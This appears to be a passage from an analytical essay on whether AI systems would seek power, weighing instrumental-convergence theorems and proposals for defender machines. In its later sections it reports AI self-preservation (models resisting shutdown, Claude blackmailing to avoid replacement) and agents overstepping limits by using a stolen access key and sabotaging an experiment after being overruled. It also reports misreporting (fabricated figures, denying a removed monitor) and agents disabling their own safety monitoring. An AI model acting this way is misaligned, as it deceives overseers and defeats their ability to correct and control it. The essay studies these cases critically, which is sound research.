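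That reply only partly succeeds, because the agent in the Bit Universe would still fill the region with 1s. Designers would have to make the agent care about the right things in the region, and care enough. But the theorems do not show that designers would fail at this, so anyone who expects failure needs another argument.

Turner and colleagues' theorems show that keeping options open, and so avoiding shutdown, is optimal for most reward functions. But Thorstad notes that a machine with the goal of benefiting humanity or saving the whales would also have reason to put itself in a good position to do so. The theorems help explain why a machine already trying to disempower humanity might be hard to switch off, but they do much less to show that a machine would try to disempower humanity in the first place.

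Thorstad's most important objection concerns the word "most", which here means most ways of shuffling a reward function's scores. He asks us to imagine him choosing between helping an old lady across the road, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the scores would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four scores to the four actions. Helping scores highest in only six of them, even though adding crimes to the list has not made him any more likely to commit one.

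A trained system may be in a similar position. Training is far from perfect, but it doesn't assign scores at random, and a system that has learned a good deal about what people value may be very unlikely to end up with the shuffled version. Turner and colleagues' theory covers optimal policies, and they left extending it to learned ones for future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* went beyond optimal agents, but its results still depend on how many of the possible ways to target a system lead to power.

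In his second argument against counting, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. In the earlier example, going left meant shutdown and going right led to a room with three final destinations. If nine sheep-counting destinations replace shutdown, nine of the twelve possible destinations are on the left, so going left is best for 75% of the ways of ordering the scores.

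If the counting argument is a good guide to behaviour, developers can easily make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a clever agent would obviously see all the sheep-counting states there as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do. Thorstad's point seems correct, but the robot in Russell's example still has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it wants to deliver coffee and can't do so from Dreamland.

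Other arguments for catastrophe start from misaligned goals instead of theorems. Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. One simulated agent lost reward for every unwatered tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and later collected keys and ignored the chests. But these were very simple systems, and their mistakes were far smaller than disempowering humanity. To do that, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything.

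Thorstad doubts that more capable systems would make such crude mistakes. The arguments seem to require a machine clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand what people meant, which Thorstad calls the "wise fool problem". To illustrate this, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had only one aim, to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

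This is decent evidence that such models understand what people find acceptable, but weak evidence about what an agent would do with a real opportunity, because a model gives up nothing by answering a hypothetical question. As Thorstad also recognises, an agent can understand a rule without being motivated to follow it.

### What if the goals really were random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants an assumption that Thorstad attacks, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, so we have no reason to expect it to prefer any one outcome to another. Gallow then asks whether such an agent would tend to seek resources, technology or its own survival.

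In a single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is more likely to prefer an option with more predictable results. An option that could lead to many different outcomes gets an average of their scores, which is rarely very high or very low. An option with a certain outcome gets that outcome's score, so it is more often the best available (and more often the worst). If the scores follow a normal distribution, the spread in an option's value is proportional to √(*P*₁² + *P*₂² + …), where each *P* is the probability of one outcome. The square root is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss.

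Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources generally makes the future more predictable. Becoming more intelligent might make it less predictable, because the agent can't be sure what it would choose afterwards.

When an agent has a series of choices, two other tendencies appear. One is to keep its present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, but could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose *a*. It could keep its desires and get *a*, keep them and get *b*, or change them and get *a*. If it scores these three outcomes at random, there is a two-thirds chance that the highest-scoring one is an outcome in which it keeps its desires. This supports one item on Bostrom's list and is a problem for LeCun's plan to correct objectives later.

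The agent also tends to favour choices that lead to more choices. If it can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, today's prize will be its favourite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait. This tendency isn't the same as wanting to survive. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If an agent with random desires commits to a complete plan at the start, it will probably play, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

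It is even less clear that such an agent would get rid of humanity. Gallow points out that a world without people might offer fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on us. A tendency can also make an outcome more likely while leaving it improbable. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are unlikely to pick 500,000,000, even though they are more likely to pick it than 456,034.

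Some of the replies accept much of this. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats people's ability to override a system as a cost to that system whatever its goal, says its argument uses only the tendencies towards keeping desires and having more choices. It also argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes success less likely whatever other biases the agent has. That seems right, but it is a reason to avoid being stopped, which is still far from ruling the world. The paper concedes that it is unclear how large these biases are. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is more sceptical than Gallow, and argues that instrumental rationality does not even require an agent to preserve its goals.

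Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent sub-goal, partly because he and Gallow describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets the agent care about how it gets a result. Calculating pi after seizing a data centre and calculating it without seizing one are then different outcomes, and the agent might prefer either, so no option can contain everything that another offers. In Tarsney's model, different choices can lead to the same outcome, so one option can offer everything another does and more. For example, an agent given free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it, so learning never reduces its options.

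Which model is more realistic depends on what training teaches a system to care about. Tarsney's model fits better if the system learns to care only about results. If it also learns to dislike certain methods, Gallow is right that we can't ignore those dislikes when we ask whether it would seek power. Even Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophe and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

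### Goals that make power worth little

Neither Thorstad nor Gallow shows that every goal would be safe, so the goals developers give their systems matter. Some features of a goal make power much less useful for achieving it.

One reason is that a system may have a short horizon, meaning that it gives little weight to later rewards. Suppose it can get a reward of 1 at every step indefinitely, or get nothing for ten steps while it gathers resources and then get 2 at every step. If each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, gathering resources is better only when 2γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, or γ is above about 0.93. With a lower γ, the system would do better to start on its task immediately. Turner and colleagues' results also allow for this. If only the next state matters and scores are random, the agent in the earlier example is equally likely to prefer being off or being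 in the room, because the three doors beyond the room no longer affect its choice. But companies also want systems that plan years ahead, and those need long horizons.

A limited aim also gives an AI less reason to seize power. Gallow describes an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would be irrational because it would make the customer wait longer. Similarly, a coffee robot that is 95% sure of delivering the only cup it cares about can raise its chance of success by at most 5 percentage points, so any attempt to seize power with more than a 5% chance of failure is worse than carrying on. A robot that wants as many cups as possible can always gain more, and might try to seize power even for a small chance of controlling the world's coffee supply. But a limited aim protects people only while seizing power has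 some drawback or risk.

Thorstad suggests limiting the total value an agent can assign to outcomes, or making it averse to risk. Suppose a robot can either deliver 100 cups for certain or take a 10% chance of delivering 5,000 and otherwise none. If the robot values every cup equally, the gamble is worth 500 and the certain delivery 100, so it gambles. If the value it assigns is the square root of the number of cups, the gamble is worth about 7.1 and the certain delivery 10, so it declines. But it would still gamble if the prize were more than 10,000 cups. Risk aversion could also backfire if the system judged leaving people in charge to be riskier than taking control.

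Finally, developers can restrict the means a system may use. Thorstad proposes having the system estimate the probability that people would judge an action morally non-catastrophic, then multiply the action's value by that probability or by its square. Suppose seizing a laboratory is worth 1,000 to the system and has a 1% probability of being judged non-catastrophic, while an ordinary plan is worth 5 and has a probability of 100%. Multiplying by the probability leaves the seizure worth 10, so the system still prefers it, but multiplying by the square reduces its value to 0.1, so the system chooses the ordinary plan. Thorstad also suggests ignoring any action whose probability falls below some threshold, which would rule out the seizure however valuable it was. All of these rules depend on the estimate, so none of them would stop a system that wrongly put the seizure's probability at 99%.

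A system might also stop short of domination because it cares about other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such systems to countries, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least modestly about the people in rival countries. Such concern protects people less when the system has more to gain. A modest concern may be enough to stop a system from harming people for a slightly larger budget, but not nearly enough if it could gain control of the world's resources.

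## The case that opposing machines would keep the peace

Other machines might stop a system from seizing power even if its own goals don't. LeCun and Zador treated this as a fallback, but the argument doesn't depend on their confidence in ordinary safeguards.

### A machine built to beat another machine

LeCun had the idea at least three years before the 2019 thread. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun imagined that someone had built a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with a very broad range of abilities. People could then build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. LeCun argued that the narrow AI would win if both had the same computing resources, because it could use all of them for the fight, while the AGI would also have to use some for taking over the world.

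LeCun marked the post as not really serious, so Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left that part unanswered. In 2019 LeCun made the proposal again without the disclaimer, as the last of his five points against Russell in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that the second machine would "win every time" if it had similar computing resources, arguing that specialised machines always beat general ones.

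Suppose an AGI and the machine defending against it each have 100 units of computing power, although their resources might well be unequal. If the AGI uses 60 units on taking over the world, it has 40 left to protect itself from a defender using all 100. But the AGI could first use all 100 to defeat the defender and then turn to the rest of the world. Splitting its effort would hurt it only if it was in a hurry or didn't know about the defender. The defender may also have to split its effort between finding the AGI and guarding whatever the AGI might attack.

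### Do specialised machines always win?

LeCun still defends a version of the claim about specialists. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more of them. Tasks can also interfere during training, so that learning one makes the system worse at another. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that job. The paper also cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem.

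This supports a weaker claim than "every time". The theorem is about all possible problems taken together, including ones that nobody will ever face, so we can't use it to predict which of two machines would win a particular fight. Goldfeder and colleagues claim only that a specialist can typically make larger gains. They also allow that a broad system might match a specialist if it contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. An AGI could presumably do the same, or write a separate program just for fighting the defender. In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, LeCun said the protein models that work well are specialised, but mentioned a hope that more generic ones will come.

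Chess looks like the best case for specialists. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the general language models tested, OpenAI's o3 on its low setting, did better than the average chess.com player, who is rated about 611. The world's best human player is rated 2839 there, and good chess programs are stronger still. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played 20 games against the chess program Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 2200. The typical game ended about even, but Gemini chose its moves from a list that Stockfish supplied. Most of the other general models ended up in hopeless positions against Stockfish at a much weaker setting.

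These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may play better. Their own skill also may not matter, because Stockfish is free and a general agent with access to a computer could run it to play as well as the specialist.

Some chess results point the other way. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used one general learning method to master chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it beat Stockfish, which programmers had designed for chess alone. However, AlphaZero learned each game separately, so the program that won at chess was also a specialist in a sense. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a model with a standard language-model design that, after training on chess, reached an estimated rating of 2630, above roughly 90% of human grandmasters. An older chess-playing language model in the same comparison lost every game to Stockfish's weakest setting because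 it kept making illegal moves. Specialised training can therefore help enormously, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine will perform well.

LeCun could find better support in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, with Russell as a co-author) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than people do. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it. They did so by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts could learn and repeat the method. So a machine built only to defeat one opponent may not need to match that opponent's general skill.

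However, KataGo is itself a specialist, and the weakness remained even after training designed to remove it. A defender could have a similar weakness, and an AGI would have reason to look for it. Wang and colleagues were also able to practise on KataGo, while people facing a new and dangerous AGI might not get any practice.

Security is closer to the situation LeCun had in mind, and a real case now exists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on some of OpenAI's most advanced models attacked Hugging Face (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. Other AI agents then analyzed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a task that would usually take days. By then the attacker had collected credentials and spent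 a weekend moving through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

The defenders won in the end, but not with a machine designed solely to neutralise the attacker. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then used GLM-5.2, a general-purpose Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, said that such restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can get capable models anyway. LeCun's condition about similar computing resources is therefore incomplete, because defenders also need to be free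 to use them. (OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted users.)

LeCun instead blamed the incident on improperly isolated environments, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. He may be right, but that would still mean an ordinary safeguard failed at one of the leading AI companies, which is a good reason to want a defender as well.

A weaker version of LeCun's proposal still seems plausible. A general model that does nothing but defence may well have an advantage over a similar model with other things to do. But a narrow defender would also have been reassuring because a machine with only one skill can't do much else if it goes wrong. If good defenders have to be general models, people lose that reassurance.

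### Protector robots and the cost of attacking

Zador imagined robots whose sole aim was to stop other robots from killing people, and presumed they would be at least as well armed as the coffee robot. A coffee robot considering violence would then have to allow for the chance of losing. The protectors would not need to win every fight, as long as they made attacking too risky to be worthwhile.

We can add a protector to the earlier calculation. As before, the robot gets 1 for delivering the coffee, the human switches it off with probability *p*, and disabling the switch reduces its reward by *c*. Let *q* now be the probability that the protector stops a robot that attacks the switch, in which case no coffee arrives. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 1 − *p*, but attacking it is now worth only 1 − *q* − *c*. The robot therefore attacks only if

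*p* > *q* + *c*

With *p* = 0.05, *c* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95 and attacking it is worth 0.89, so the robot leaves it alone. The protector deters the attack even though it would stop only one attack in ten, because the robot has little to gain from attacking.

Now suppose the robot can disable the protector first, which reduces its reward by a further 0.02. It is then certain to deliver the coffee, and gets 1 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.97. That is more than 0.95, so it attacks both the protector and the switch. Raising *q*, even to 1, wouldn't change this, because a disabled protector can't stop anything. The robot's choice depends instead on how hard the protector is to disable.

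People could build more than one protector, each with a separate 10% chance of stopping the robot. The table gives the robot's reward from its best available attack, which it compares with the reward of 0.95 for leaving the switch alone.

| Protection | Best attack | Does the robot attack? |
|---|---|---|
| No protector | 0.99 | Yes |
| One that the robot can't disable | 0.89 | No |
| One that costs 0.02 to disable | 0.97 | Yes |
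| Three that cost 0.02 each to disable | 0.93 | No |
| Three with a shared flaw, costing 0.02 to disable together | 0.97 | Yes |

Three protectors keep the peace here when they have different weaknesses, but three copies of the same protector are no better than one. This matters in practice because copying a machine is much cheaper than designing a different one.

An attempt to disable a protector may also fail. If the attempt lowers the robot's utility by *d* and fails with probability *r*, and failure means the robot gets no coffee, then attacking both is worthwhile only if *p* > *r* + *c* + *d*. With the same figures, any *r* above 0.02 deters the robot, but if the chance of a shutdown rises to 50%, *r* has to be above 0.47. People are most likely to switch a machine off when they have begun to distrust it, so the protector would have to be hardest to defeat then.

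The coffee robot also has unusually little to gain from an attack. Suppose a successful attack would give it control of a coffee shop, worth 5, instead of a single cup, worth 1. A protector that the robot couldn't disable would then have to stop about 81% of attacks to deter it, instead of 4%. Zador's argument is therefore quite strong for machines that run ordinary errands, but much weaker for the ambitious systems that worry Russell.

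Deterrence also depends on the robot's estimate of the risk. A robot that doesn't know about the protector, or wrongly thinks it has found a way around it, will attack anyway. The protector then has to win the fight, and a 10% chance of winning is no longer reassuring.

### Why power-seekers might settle for less

A protector may be unnecessary if conflict is already damaging enough to deter the machines from fighting. The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that powerful agents with different aims usually cooperate with, avoid or ignore one another. The evidence comes from both animals and people. Large companies in the same industry, and even rival criminal organisations, seldom try to wipe each other out, because they can usually do better by finding new markets or informally dividing up existing ones.

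Part of the reason is that a campaign to destroy someone tends to take more resources as it goes on. The target adapts and hits back, and small groups in desperate circumstances have often done great damage to much larger ones. An AI system that wanted more electricity could try to seize the grid, but developing another source of energy or sharing the existing one might take fewer resources.

Brennan-Marquez argues that greater capability can't by itself settle whether a machine would destroy its opponents, because it would make avoidance and cooperation easier as well as destruction. Suppose avoiding a competitor takes a system 5 units of resources a year, while destroying it takes 200 units once. Destruction uses less in total only after 40 years. If the system becomes so capable that both figures fall by 90%, to 0.5 and 20, the break-even point is still 40 years. But if avoidance falls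 to 0.5 and destruction falls by 99%, to 2, the break-even point is four years.

So Brennan-Marquez is right that the relative cost matters, and that we can't predict it from capability alone. Brennan-Marquez then infers, less convincingly, that we should expect machines to follow the historical pattern unless we have a particular reason to expect a change. But not knowing how a ratio will change isn't much of a reason to think it will stay the same. The ratio also matters less to a system with a very long horizon, which would have more than 40 years to recover the cost.

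Another problem with the human examples is that the rivals in them are subject to governments. Companies put up with their competitors partly because the law forbids them to burn down one another's factories, and even criminal gangs have some of their members imprisoned. If machines had no such authority above them, the record of companies and gangs would be a less useful guide to how they would behave. If they did have one, that authority would be keeping some of the peace that the argument credits to the balance between the machines.

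Brennan-Marquez wrote mainly about relations between a misaligned AI and humanity. The argument may apply better to rival machines, which would probably be more evenly matched. But a settlement that suits two machines may do little for people, and Brennan-Marquez accepts that humans could still suffer a catastrophe as collateral damage.

### A population of machines that correct one another

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), some of them at King's College London, go further and argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that people should deliberately create AI systems with conflicting goals. They begin by arguing that perfect alignment is impossible. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. The researchers argue that any AI system general enough to count as AGI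 would be unpredictable in a similar way. Putting a second system in charge of it wouldn't help, because that system would be just as unpredictable.

*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a sufficiently expressive formal system contains true statements that it can't prove. An AI system that encountered such a statement would have to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, with unpredictable results. A system limited to very simple arithmetic would avoid the problem, but it couldn't be an AGI.

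These theorems rule out a method that works for every possible program, but people can still prove that a particular program has a particular property, and programmers sometimes do. A system also isn't necessarily dangerous just because we can't predict everything it will do. The argument is also a problem for the researchers' own solution. They say it is impossible to decide in general whether the behaviour of a group of agents will converge, so nobody could guarantee that a mixed population would stay balanced.

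Their solution, "agentic neurodivergence", is for developers to give different agents different objectives. One might try to produce the best outcomes overall, another to follow moral rules, another to find the truth and another to explore new ideas. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) explains that no single system would be allowed to dominate, and that if one became harmful, the others could counterbalance it.

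To test the idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical questions, including euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, in two separate groups. In the first, which they classed as proprietary and which included ChatGPT and LLaMA, a human tried to unsettle the models with provocative arguments. In the second, made up of open models, two of the models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to argue for contrary or extreme views. The agents took turns, and a debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The debates produced 1,029 comments in total.

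The researchers then looked for changes of opinion, using an index that combined each comment's meaning, emotional tone and complexity. The proprietary models seldom changed their positions and kept to a small range of ideas. The open models changed theirs often, mostly under the influence of the two troublemakers, and their comments formed more than 12 clusters of ideas. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the open group was more resilient, because it was less likely to settle on a single harmful view.

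The results could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. The subversive agents did most of the influencing, and on subjects such as euthanasia they pushed the open models towards riskier positions. If one bad agent can persuade the others, a mixed population might spread bad behaviour instead of correcting it. King's College London says that the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they were already harmful. That is plausible, but the debates mostly tested whether models could be led astray, not whether harmful ones could be corrected.

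Changing a system's opinion is also very different from stopping it. The experiment measured what models said in a conversation, not whether one system could prevent another from copying itself or taking over a computer, as a countervailing system would have to do. The proposal also leaves open who would make sure that no system dominated. If people could already ensure that, they would have much less need for the machines to balance one another.

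Diversity still has some value, since three protectors with different flaws did better than three identical ones. But that depends on the protectors being hard to defeat in different ways. Giving them different moral philosophies wouldn't necessarily achieve this if they all ran on the same software.

### Who would control the defenders?

When Zador proposed protector robots, Russell answered that the NRA would presumably approve. The NRA, the main American gun lobby, has long argued that armed citizens are the best protection against armed criminals. Russell didn't explain the comparison, but Bengio took it to mean that people could end up worse off, because the protectors would have weapons and could be misaligned too.

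We can put rough numbers on this worry. Suppose that without a defender there is a 2% chance that some AI system causes a catastrophe. A defender would prevent 80% of these catastrophes, leaving a risk of 0.4%, but it has a 1% chance of causing one itself. The total is then about 1.4%, so people are safer with the defender. If the defender's own risk were 2%, the total would be about 2.4% and they would be better off without it. In general, a defender helps only if

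*m* < *s* × *k*

where *m* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *k* is the chance that the other systems cause one without it, and *s* is the share of those catastrophes that it prevents. Since *s* can't be more than 1, the defender has to be safer than everything it guards against put together. This might be easy if it guards against thousands of careless developers' systems. It would be much harder if its main job were to watch one very capable system that the same company had trained in the same way.

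Bengio has since taken a similar position. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he agrees that AI systems could help people resist rogue ones, for example by improving cybersecurity or detecting dangerous pathogens. He also thinks a large and varied set of safe systems would help if they were about as intelligent as the rogue. But he says the defenders would probably have to be safe and aligned in the first place, and that he wouldn't rely on them alone. So defenders may protect people from somebody else's mistakes, but only if developers already know how to build at least some trustworthy machines. Bengio doubts they know this yet, and told a World Economic Forum podcast that AI systems have goals "that we did not put in".

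In 2019 LeCun replied to Bengio that the defenders would be police for machines, not an army. This improves on Zador's version because an army needs the means to kill people, while a defender might need only the means to cut off a computer's network connection. LeCun also told Gizmodo that checks and balances already stop bad actors from gaining unlimited power and would do the same with AI.

However, a limit on the defender's authority can have the same gaps as the coffee robot's safeguards. Suppose a rogue system has spread to the computers that run a hospital. The defender's authority would cover shutting them down, since that is an action against an AI system, but the shutdown could kill patients.

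Like the coffee robot, the defender may have a reason to disable its own off switch, because it can't neutralise rogue machines while it is switched off. Zador's solution would be to build a second defender to watch the first, but someone would then have to trust the second one.

Human police forces have a partial answer to this problem. Courts can punish officers, governments can dismiss them, and officers depend on the rest of society for their pay. People would also have direct control over a defender's objectives, which LeCun emphasised, as long as the defender let them use it.

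Developers could also give the defender very limited powers, such as only the ability to disconnect machines in one data centre. It could then do less damage if it went wrong, and people could replace it more easily. But a capable rogue would find it easier to escape, for example by copying itself to a data centre the defender couldn't reach.

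## What current AI systems do when power would help them

How much people need defenders depends partly on what AI systems do when more access, more resources or staying switched on would help them. In 2019 nobody had an agent capable enough to test. Researchers can now put a model in a position like that of Russell's coffee robot and watch what it does, and AI companies have begun to publish cases from their own work.

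### Resisting shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the experiment closest to the coffee robot scenario. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Schlatter's team asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. If the model still answered later problems, the researchers counted it as resisting. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

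Clearer instructions made the models resist shutdown less often, but the effect varied by model. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

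Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave three leading models instructions for allowing the shutdown. The models stopped resisting, even when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. They also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished their assigned problems. The main alternative explanation is therefore that the models resisted because they had two conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority.

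This is good evidence against a survival instinct, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on one. A model that gets around a shutdown because it has maths left to do is behaving much like his coffee robot. The follow-up tests suggest that the sub-goal of avoiding shutdown was weak, since a clear instruction was usually enough to override it. LeCun expected safeguards to work in roughly this way, although Grok 4 needed a very emphatic instruction.

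Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the maths task, that one study of one task can't support broad conclusions, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. But Grok 4 accounted for most of it only when the models were told to comply. Without that instruction, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

### Harmful action under threat of replacement

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model would harm someone to avoid being taken offline. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* reports that researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at a fictional company. Some emails said the model would soon go offline, and others implied that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When its goals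 or existence were threatened, it resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

Anthropic tested sixteen models. The Next Web (2026) reports rates of 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

The set-up makes these rates a poor guide to how models would behave in ordinary offices. The model had a reason to protect its goals, a deadline and a compromising secret about the one person in its way, so blackmail was an obvious next step in the story. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to produce results vivid enough to make the risk real to policymakers. That is a legitimate aim, but an experiment designed for it shows only that models will resort to blackmail under some conditions.

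Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of the blackmail for Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether some part of the model's later training had accidentally encouraged it, but concluded that the main problem was that Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from human text, which includes many science fiction stories about AI systems that turn on people.

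Two of their results support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model also misbehaved less after the researchers trained it on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set of such stories, combined with documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to act, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

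### Incidents during ordinary work

Agents have also overstepped their instructions when nobody was trying to tempt them. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) summarises six cases that OpenAI published in September 2026. In one, a system that needed some figures found somebody's access key online and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up. In another, a model had solved a problem correctly but had no web source to cite, so it put its own file on the internet and cited that.

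In both cases the agent took or created access because this helped with an ordinary request. OpenAI found all six cases during training or evaluation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the cases don't indicate how often its models misbehave. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI took months to discover two cases, published in October, that it called "critical".

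Later in October, OpenAI described two agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. One had instructions not to send messages, and took this to include automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor from a program it was moving, then told the user that it hadn't. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

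OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI is also testing a more worrying possibility, that its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

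Over-persistence explains the first case fairly well. It explains less of the second, because the agent had already finished the work when it denied removing the monitor. The agent may have been mistaken about what it had done, or it may have been trying to hide it, and the published descriptions don't show which.

Some of the other incidents may have a simpler cause. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within its limits for longer. An agent that has forgotten a rule can look just like one that has decided to break it. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people lump together the year's incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, even though they involve different failures.

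METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* tries to separate some of these failures by scoring each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five incidents involved some of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. When METR compiled those figures, before the October cases, no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Agents have since switched off parts of the monitoring, which makes that finding less reassuring, even though OpenAI found out.

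### Signs of improvement

Developers have become better at preventing the behaviour they know about. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice matched the best result from the test-like examples with about 1/28 as much text.

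According to Tech Times' *Anthropic Says 'Evil AI' Narratives Influenced Claude's Blackmail Behavior in Early Tests* (2026), Anthropic has seen no blackmail in controlled tests of its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward. But Haiku 4.5's result is weak evidence of how it would behave in other situations, because Anthropic trained it and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was also near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

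Researchers still find new failures when they test models in new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers in simulated jobs. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on another model, and the project leader had overruled the agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs. However, several of those ten often interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of 20 runs.

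Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. They searched for failures and adjusted this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might have done badly in a slightly different version. The scenario is also only partly about power, because the agents overrode the people in charge to stop an experiment they disapproved of, not to protect themselves or gain resources.

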